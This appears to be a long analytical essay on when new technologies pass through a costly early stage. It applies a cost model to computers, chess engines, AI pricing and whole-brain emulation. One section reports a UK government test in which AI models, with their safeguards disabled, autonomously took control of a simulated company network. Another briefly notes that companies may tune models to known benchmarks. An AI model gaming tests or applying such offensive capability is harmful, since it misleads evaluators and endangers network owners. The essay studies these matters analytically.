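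The electronic computer is a harder case for the model. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. The Roots of Progress confidently argues that nobody could have built a practical computer before the invention of the vacuum tube amplifier in 1907, because earlier machines with mechanical parts were hundreds or thousands of times slower. The reason for the delay after 1907 is less clear. People may have needed more reliable tubes, or they may have lacked only a key insight. If only the insight was missing, ENIAC met all three conditions and came after a 38-year delay in which radio makers bought huge numbers of tubes, yet it still cost several hundred thousand dollars.

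A capability is more likely to skip the expensive stage if it works on a small scale, as a spyglass or a dose of ether does. The parts of early electronic computers were cheap individually, but the smallest useful machine needed thousands of them. ENIAC could calculate the path of a shell more than 2,000 times faster than a person with a mechanical calculator, so it might have saved money for an army with enough shells to study, but not for a shop with one bookkeeper.

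### What if money can replace the missing ingredient?

In the model, nothing can replace the last ingredient. In practice, people often make up for missing knowledge by using much more of something else. For example, builders who can't calculate how much stone a bridge needs might use five times that amount. If a rich buyer can do this, the technology no longer skips the expensive early stage.

In the earlier example, the last ingredient is knowledge that arrives after 20 years, and the first version costs just under $1 million. Now suppose that people can manage without that knowledge by using 100 times as much of everything else. This brute-force version would cost $100 billion at the start, which is more than anyone can pay. After about 13 years the cost falls to the $1 billion budget, and somebody builds one. By year 20 it costs about $98 million. The missing knowledge then cuts the cost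 a hundredfold, ending an expensive stage of nearly seven years.

If doing without the knowledge multiplies the cost by *k*, the keenest buyer can afford brute force after *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) years. To skip the expensive stage, the knowledge has to arrive before then, but no earlier than *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B*/*V*) years. This is possible only if *k* is at least *B*/*V*, the ratio of what the keenest buyer will pay to what the ordinary buyer will pay. In the example, brute force that costs 1,000 times as much becomes affordable in year 20, which leaves almost no time for a skip. If it costs a million times as much, it becomes affordable in year 40, and the knowledge can arrive at any time between years 20 and 40.

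Computer chess had too small a *k* to arrive cheap. Deep Blue relied on fairly simple methods and a lot of computing power, including 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* compares programs from that era with Stockfish by simulating 10,000 matches at different speeds. It finds that better software was worth at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. IBM spent millions of dollars on chess, while a keen player might have spent $2,000 on a computer, so *B*/*V* was probably well above 1,000. On these figures, a well-funded project was always likely to beat the world champion before anyone wrote a program that could do it on a cheap computer.

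The same thing happened with cholera, where intravenous treatment was the brute-force version and came before oral rehydration.

Buyers can also accept lower quality. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a bit earlier. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Makers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed early, so the first buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this argument.

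Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti use the formula

*Y* = (Σ *Y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here *Y* is total output and each *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of one task. If σ is below 1, output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest task, even with an infinite amount of every other task. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can make up for the lack of another.

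σ can be hard to estimate even with data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies divided their research between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing got cheaper compared with wages. In their main model σ was 2.58, so computing could easily replace researchers. Their other model counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI systems. Those experiments became more expensive as the systems grew, and in this model σ was about zero, so computing could hardly replace researchers. The study had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

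Estimates like these also bear on how long the delay lasts. If cheap computing can do researchers' work, a growing stock of computers will help people find the missing knowledge sooner, before computers are cheap enough for the technology to skip its expensive early stage.

Substitution fails when using more of an existing method doesn't bring the result closer. Giving a cholera patient more plain salt water to drink makes the diarrhoea worse, and enough opium to make surgery painless may kill the patient. No number of photographic plates would have shown the bones in a living hand without X-rays. Substitution can also fail because nobody tries it. A rich patient in 1800 might have paid a fortune for painless surgery, but few people would fund an expensive attempt at something they believed was impossible.

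A technology that depends on brute force can still be cheap to use if the brute force is needed only during development. Deep Blue had to search through huge numbers of positions in every game, so its computing power was part of the unit cost. The RECOVERY trial also made up for missing knowledge with brute force, testing several drugs instead of waiting for someone to work out which would help. But the testing was a development cost, so it didn't make later patients' treatment more expensive.

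## Have AI systems skipped the expensive stage?

People applied the logic of the last-ingredient model to AI long before today's systems existed. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument that several AI researchers had made in various forms. According to this argument, computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within several decades, and somebody would write human-level AI software within about twenty years after that, so human-level AI would exist before 2060.

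Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that critics usually attack the second step, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to make it think. He and Carl Shulman found that better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but that better software often brought bigger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done in order, so ten thousand researchers probably couldn't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

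If hardware is the limit, researchers already know how to write the program and will run it as soon as they can afford a powerful enough computer. The first human-level AI will therefore take up nearly all the computing its makers can buy. If software is the limit, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they build human-level AI, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning its makers will have enough computing to run many copies at once.

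Suppose one human-level AI needs $800 million of computers and the richest project has $1 billion, so it can run one copy. If the software instead arrives 20 years later, and the cost of computers has halved every two years, each copy needs about $780,000 of hardware. A project with the same $1 billion can then run about 1,280 copies on the first day.

The number of copies matters because human-level AI could do AI research, and its discoveries could speed up the next round of research. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if this process started early, it would at first go only about as fast as hardware improved, but if it started late, it could be very sudden. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual arrival.

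AI could improve gradually even with plenty of hardware if the software depends on many small ideas. People would first have a poor AI, then a slightly better one, and so on. AI would improve suddenly only if most of its ability depended on the last idea.

### The cost of building a leading model

Language models have so far looked more like the hardware-limited case. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes most of the progress to scale. The computing used to train a leading model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown only about 1.5-fold a year, so companies have had to spend much more, with training costs rising about 3.5-fold a year.

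The companies' total computing bills are growing at a similar rate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These totals include the computing used to serve customers as well as training.

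The ability of AI systems has also risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't do this had improved by 6 points a year. Although the pace more than doubled, people could observe the improvement over two years.

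All this fits Shulman and Sandberg's prediction that an early arrival would be gradual. It is only a partial test, because they were writing about human-level AI, and current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

Their argument also counted the computing needed to run an AI, but a language model needs far more computing to train than to run. Suppose a company spends $1 billion renting computers for three months to train a model, and one copy then costs $10 an hour to run. When training ends, the same computers can run about 46,000 copies. A hardware limit on training therefore raises the development cost without making copies scarce, and the unit cost may be low from the first day.

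### The cost of using one

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by a factor of about 13 a year, roughly four times the pace the paper gives for DNA sequencing. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

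Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower but still very fast fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes their estimate that better algorithms account for about a threefold gain each year, excluding the effects of hardware prices and competition.

If prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, they halve about every three months. A capability that starts out a thousand times too expensive for ordinary users would become worthwhile for them in under three years, compared with twenty years if its price halved every two years. So an AI capability can pass through its expensive stage before most people notice it.

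But the price of a capability can fall steeply even if it was never expensive. If a scientist earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to answer an exam question, each answer costs $10. At 30 cents, o3 was already about 33 times cheaper, so the whole 725-fold fall took place below the break-even price of $10.

The comparison makes the model look better than it is, since few people need exam answers. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of a finished job to fall much more slowly. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that companies may also tune their models to well-known tests.

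The figures are also prices rather than unit costs. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75 times a year at first, but only 4.7 times a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else sells, which would make early prices overstate the cost. Another reader raised the opposite problem, that prices may understate the cost because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

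Some new abilities cost a lot per use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods help mainly by letting models make good use of much longer outputs. The user pays for that extra output on every task, so the company can't spread the cost over many customers as it can with training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the burden is temporary. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a model needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but it did so in eight months.

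Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can build a complicated website for $50,000 at first, for $5,000 after one year and for $500 after two. If a human developer would charge $20,000, the expensive stage lasts about five months. Prices may not keep falling this fast, because very small models may never handle general work well, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

The newest models keep launching at prices near the top of the range. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged twice as much per token as it had for its previous flagship. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running a standard set of tests cost $9,940, up from $4,970, for a score 5.7% higher. In some regions, a heavy user's monthly bill could pay for experienced developers. For those users, the newest model may cost more than it is worth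 on work the older model could do nearly as well, even though it is cheap for a task that only it can do.

### A hacking test that no model could pass

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI asked three OpenAI models to take control of part of the network without human help.

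| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50.

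AI seems to have skipped the expensive stage here. GPT-6 Astra is the older of the two successful models, so the relevant unit cost is its $429, not the newer model's $168. If a security firm would charge $20,000 to attempt the same job, the first model that could do it was already about 47 times cheaper.

The $429 covers the tokens in one run but not what OpenAI spent on training. Under the test for a skip, that training is a development cost, but OpenAI didn't have to recover it from hacking, because customers pay to use the general-purpose Astra models for all sorts of work. The result resembles dexamethasone in this respect, since manufacturers were already making that drug for other patients. One expensive training run can produce many abilities, and each may be cheap when someone first tries it.

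The $429 figure applies only to the test's conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and that one important Windows protection was off. The network was small and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that they still had no login details. If "working" means breaking into a real company while its security team fights back, these runs don't give a unit cost.

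The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding also exaggerates the change in ability, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through a long attack scores the same as one that fails immediately. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on many separate problems and found a large improvement from a starting point well above zero. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

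Results on an earlier, easier AISI network show the intermediate progress. AISI divided the attack on that network into 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in three of its ten attempts. The models had been improving before any of them set the record, just as aeroplanes got faster for years before one could cross the Atlantic.

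The capability may also have gone through an expensive stage, perhaps only for months, that nobody tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed with the budget and tools that AISI gave it, but it might have succeeded with a hundred times the budget or an expert guiding it. The results show that the first recorded success was cheap, but they don't show that success was impossible earlier at a higher price.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden, cheap AI

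Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much larger skip. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that works more like the brain.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The instructions for building one fit in the human genome, and the same design has produced farming, science and rockets without a new version for each. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. In his view, language models lack this core and make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He doubts they will ever be able to start a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

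Byrnes guesses that once researchers find the core, about one gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level AI and run it at human speed. He puts the training requirement at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research.

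He expects such a short gap because of how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful early but struggles to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI has to work things out for itself, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go well past it.

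In the last-ingredient model, the missing ingredient is an idea, and the hardware is already sold for playing video games. If Byrnes is right about the graphics card, the overhang already exists, and the AI will be cheap whether the idea arrives next year or in 2050. This would be Shulman and Sandberg's late, sudden case, after a period in which language models followed their early, gradual one.

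A common objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea if it existed. Byrnes concedes that this is usually true of very profitable ideas, but points out that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. For example, he cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. Another objection is that existing AI will find the missing idea while steadily speeding up research. Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids, much like search engines. He adds that even if they make the discovery, the AI that follows will be just as sudden and dangerous.

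The estimate of one graphics card is the weakest part of the case that AI skips the expensive stage. It rests on Byrnes's views about which of the brain's computations matter, and nobody has built a system that could confirm them. A gaming card performs very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. If the AI needed 10<sup>20</sup>, the very high figure from the 2010 discussion of brain emulation, it would take a million cards, or $2 billion of hardware at $2,000 each. An AI may need much less than an emulation because it doesn't have to copy a particular brain, but the range of estimates is so wide that AI could clearly skip the expensive stage or go through a long one.

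Even if the finished program runs on one card, finding it may take far more computing, as it did with Stockfish. First versions of software also tend to be inefficient. Byrnes expects researchers to fix the worst inefficiencies while the new AI is still unimpressive, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of work could shorten to weeks.

Paul Christiano's general view of technology suggests that people should be able to build weaker, more expensive versions of an AI system before the method works well, because extra speed, size and copies could make up for a flawed design. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something specific held it back, and that he can't think of anything that would allow an impressive brain-like AI but block a superintelligent one for long. If researchers did get stuck, he says, they could draw on a "neuroscience overhang"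 of about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. But developers often discover what is holding a technology back only when they try to improve it, so his failure to think of an obstacle is limited evidence that there isn't one.

Much of the disagreement is about whether language models can reach the same abilities before brain-like AI does. If they can, they are the expensive brute-force version, and brain-like AI would follow them as Stockfish followed Deep Blue. If they can't reach those abilities at any price, as Byrnes believes, there would be no expensive stage, and the first system that has them could run on a card that costs about as much as a good laptop.

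## What does a brain emulation need, and what does each part cost today?

A brain emulation needs a detailed scan, a working model built from it, and a computer to run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a roadmap for all three in 2008. The fullest update is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Zanichelli and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in January 2026. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

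### Scanning the brain

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain, so it happens after death. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, set it in resin and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, and software follows every neuron from one slice to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

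The tracing software sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, so even a rare error can lead the tracing to the wrong place. People therefore have to check and correct the tracing, which is called proofreading.

The first connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, came out in 1986 after 15 years of work on about 300 neurons. In 2024 researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far.

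Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece researchers have traced in detail is one cubic millimetre, or a five-hundredth of the brain, and by early 2025 proofreaders had finished only about 2% of its neurons. The original data release for a similar piece of human brain included 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the first worm connectome at $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. On average, the cost has halved about every five years, much more slowly than for computers. But some of the gains were sudden. Tracing a fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in a 2018 project and about 19 minutes in the project that produced the 2024 map.

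Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. Proofreading a single neuron of one of the hardest kinds takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 even at $10 an hour.

Mapping a whole mouse brain would cost an estimated $8–22 billion, nearly all of it for people to correct the software's mistakes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that puts imaging at $200–300 million, using 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and human proofreading at $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit trying to make most of this work unnecessary, adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer.

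Newer software could reduce the largest cost, proofreading. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that learned what real neurons look like from thousands that people had already checked. It rejects joins that would produce an implausible neuron. On high-quality images, it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that gain held across a whole mouse brain, the $7–21 billion proofreading cost would fall to about $83–250 million. Nobody has yet shown that it holds on other kinds of images or at that scale.

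Expansion microscopy could lower the cost of imaging. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue many times over, so that an ordinary light microscope can show connections that were previously too small for it. In 2025 a team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy. Their microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, but it is a standard instrument, while an advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

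E11 Bio's method makes neurons easier to tell apart. A virus carries genes into the brain, and these genes make each neuron produce its own mix of up to 18 marker proteins. Coloured antibodies reveal the mix, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The virus has to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better versions that doctors could inject into the blood reaches 5–20% of brain cells. A person would also need the injection while alive.

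Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, but elsewhere in the same essay he expects the first one to cost a few hundred million dollars and later ones tens of millions. Marblestone and Payne say in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the price could soon be closer to $30 million. Payne runs E11 Bio, so this estimate is partly a developer's forecast for his own method.

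### Scaling up to a human brain

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimetres and that of a human brain as about 1,200,000, which is 2,400 times as much. The simplest way to estimate the figures for a human connectome is to multiply the mouse figures by 2,400.

| Estimate | Mouse | Human, at 2,400 times the cost |
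|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, imaging only | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Wellcome, proofreading only | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Schons, newer methods | $100 million | $240 billion |
| Marblestone and Payne, near future | $30 million | $72 billion |

Proofreading may scale with the number of neurons rather than with volume, and human brains have fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than mouse brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 1,230 times as many as a mouse brain, so scaling by neuron count would roughly halve the proofreading figures. Schons multiplies by about a thousand and gets around $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. The first costs more because its total includes the microscopes.

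These estimates are extrapolated from a mouse project that hasn't happened. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to be about one cent. According to Schons, proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, so the price would have to fall by a factor of 100,000.

Time is as much of a problem as money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses an estimate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would take four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. Multiplying by 2,400 gives 192,000 microscope-years for a human brain. To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,200 of these microscopes, and only a handful of places in the world have more than one or two.

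The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while one estimate puts all the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Storage is the easier problem, though, because researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the images of a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes, around a thousandth of the world's storage.

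### Turning the scan into a working model

A connectome shows which neurons touch and how many contacts they have, but not how strongly one affects another. Suppose neuron A touches neuron B at ten points, and B fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts. A signal from A makes B fire if each contact adds 1.5 millivolts but not if each adds 0.5, and the connectome could look the same in both cases.

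*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) lists other things missing from a wiring map, including how connections between neurons change with learning and how a surge of a signalling chemical such as octopamine affects the nervous system. Neurons also differ in how easily they fire and how quickly they recover.

Researchers activated neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm accounts for them.

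Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, even though its connectome has been available for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), connects 136 simulated neurons to a virtual body that senses its surroundings and zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. Its builders checked only five kinds of neuron against direct electrical recordings. They inferred the rest and adjusted the connections until the overall activity looked right. The model doesn't yet cover the other half of the nervous system or any other behaviour.

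Matching the brain's overall activity is weak evidence that a model's settings are right, because many different settings can produce the same pattern. A model with the wrong settings may look right until someone tests it in a situation that wasn't used to tune it.

#### Fruit flies

Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built the best-known fly model in 2024. They took the connections from the fly connectome and used another program's predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and recovery time because nobody could measure these for each cell. They tuned a single number, the strength of each contact between neurons, so that simulated sugar on the fly's taste neurons would trigger the neuron that extends its feeding tube.

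This simple model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming, including some in which researchers switched particular neurons on or off in living flies. So wiring alone can determine a good deal of behaviour, at least for short reflexes. But the simulated neurons don't fire until somebody stimulates them, and the model can't reproduce learning, singing or courtship.

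In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards smells and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was the one from 2024, and that the new part, the link to the body, was not yet public.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence about the brain behind it, because another team had already taught a virtual fly to walk and fly using an ordinary artificial neural network, without any map of a fly's brain. The Eon fly is at best a partial emulation until Eon shows that the wiring is responsible, by changing the simulated brain and getting the same change in behaviour that a real fly shows after the same operation.

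#### Fish, mice and people

Young zebrafish may offer a better test because they are transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to images, then scanned the same fish's brain. They expected to finish its connectome in 2026. With the recordings and connectome from the same fish, researchers can check whether a neuron's structure predicts its activity. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, although Schons expects repeats to be much cheaper.

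Mouse models are bigger but are based on less information. In 2025 a team used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections in the mouse cortex. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the biological details came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Nobody has a complete map of any particular mouse's cortex, so the simulation is a model of a typical one.

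The largest human model, from Fudan University in China, has 86 billion simulated neurons. Its wiring comes from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is about a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the team had to guess how neurons connect. The model's activity partly matched that person's brain scans. The model shows that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but not that anyone knows how to set them up.

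Stanford researchers announced in November 2026 that they plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

#### Can anyone measure what is missing?

The obvious remedy is to record every neuron in a living brain and adjust the model until it matches the recording. Nobody has done this for any adult animal. The most complete recording of *C. elegans* covers about half its neurons for a few minutes, partly because the worm's body twists, which makes the neurons hard to track.

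In the 1980s, by Schons's figures, researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second. They can now record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20,000 times as much data. Recording a complete human brain would require a further 860,000-fold increase, which would take more than fifty years even at the historical pace. That pace probably can't continue, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so. The method also requires genetically altering the neurons to make them glow, which nobody does in people.

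Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules in small animals and applying them to large ones. If researchers can measure everything about a fish's neurons, they may learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and its proteins, which they can examine after death. Encouragingly, the size of a connection in slices of mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Nobody knows how many other properties researchers could predict this way, or whether rules from fish would apply to people.

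Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs only the details of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, not an understanding of how they add up to thought. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the missing data on properties such as firing thresholds amount to about 1,000 bits per neuron, or 10<sup>14</sup> bits for a human brain. That is far less than the wiring diagram takes up and would fit on one large hard drive, but no instrument can read these data from a brain.

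Schons thinks a serious attempt to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, would cost about $100 million. He doesn't expect the first human models to copy a particular person, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Such a model wouldn't be a whole brain emulation in the usual sense, though that might not matter to an employer.

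### Running the model

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> calculations per second. The range is wide because nobody knew how much detail an emulation needs. The requirement is near the low end if a coarse description of neural activity is enough, and near the high end if the computer must track molecules inside each cell. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the requirement radically uncertain.

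Schons estimates the computing power needed for the simplest useful case, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. A mouse brain would need about 20 of the graphics chips that AI companies use, and a human brain would need about 20,000, together performing 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second.

To price these cases, suppose one such chip costs $30,000, performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second and runs constantly for five years. The table leaves out electricity, buildings and staff.

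| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Chips | Hardware price | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 2008 range | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | $30,000 | $0.70 |
| Simple neurons (Schons) | 10<sup>19</sup> | 20,000 | $600 million | $14,000 |
| Near the middle of the 2008 range | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | $300 billion | $7 million |
| Top of the 2008 range | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | $3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $700 trillion |

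If an emulated engineer replaced a human paid $100 an hour, the emulation would be a bargain in the first row and cost about 140 times as much as the human in the second. In the last row, the hardware would cost more than 200,000 times what the world produces in a year. These prices could easily be several times too high or too low. For instance, supercomputers built for more precise arithmetic cost about $600 million for 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second, which would put the simple-neuron case at $4 billion. But an error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs.

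The figure in the second row is probably too low for an emulation that could do useful work as an engineer. Simple models of this kind usually leave out the lasting changes in connections that store memories, so an emulation built from them couldn't remember yesterday's meeting.

The calculation also assumes that the chips stay busy, which is hard because simulated neurons constantly exchange signals. The Fudan team's model used about 14,000 chips and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from one another.

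That bottleneck is also easing more slowly than chips are getting faster. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of moving data in and out of memory has grown 1.6-fold and that of connections between chips 1.4-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates from processing speed alone will therefore expect cheap emulation too soon.

Better software could offset some of this. Most simulations update every neuron and connection about 10,000 times per second of simulated time, although real neurons often fire only a few times a second. Updating only when a neuron fires could cut the calculations by a few orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed to work this way, holds 1.15 billion simulated neurons. About 75 of these machines would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but it would take nearly 800 to match even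 a low estimate of its connections.

### Which ingredient looks last?

The best evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Its connectome has existed since 1986, and Schons says a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Researchers have had the scan and the computing power for four decades, but they still can't make a model that behaves like the worm in general because they lack the data and rules for setting up the neurons. Schons regards this as the main obstacle to better models, as do Zanichelli and colleagues.

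The worm may be unusually difficult, though. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of firing, it relies heavily on chemicals that bypass the wiring, and it keeps moving. The fly model got much further with cruder assumptions.

Scanning could plausibly be the last part of a human brain emulation to be ready. If researchers learn the rules from flies and fish in the next decade or two, they could have a good method for building a working model but no human connectome to apply it to. Wellcome and E11 Bio both consider proofreading the biggest obstacle to mapping a mouse brain, and a human brain is over a thousand times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful about scanning than about recording activity, because many microscopes can image dead tissue over a long period, whereas recording a living brain faces physical limits.

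Computing will be the last part to become cheap enough only if the model needs much more detail than simple neurons. The 2010 commenter who compared emulations to early portable telephones expected this, and nobody can yet rule it out. If the model needs 10<sup>22</sup> calculations per second, emulation will have to wait for cheaper computers even with a perfect scan and a perfect set of rules.

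Eon Systems is far more optimistic, and planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years. It would need a mouse connectome, which nobody has. Schons accepts that AI will speed up some of the work, as it has with tracing, but doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged.

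## Would the first brain emulation be cheap?

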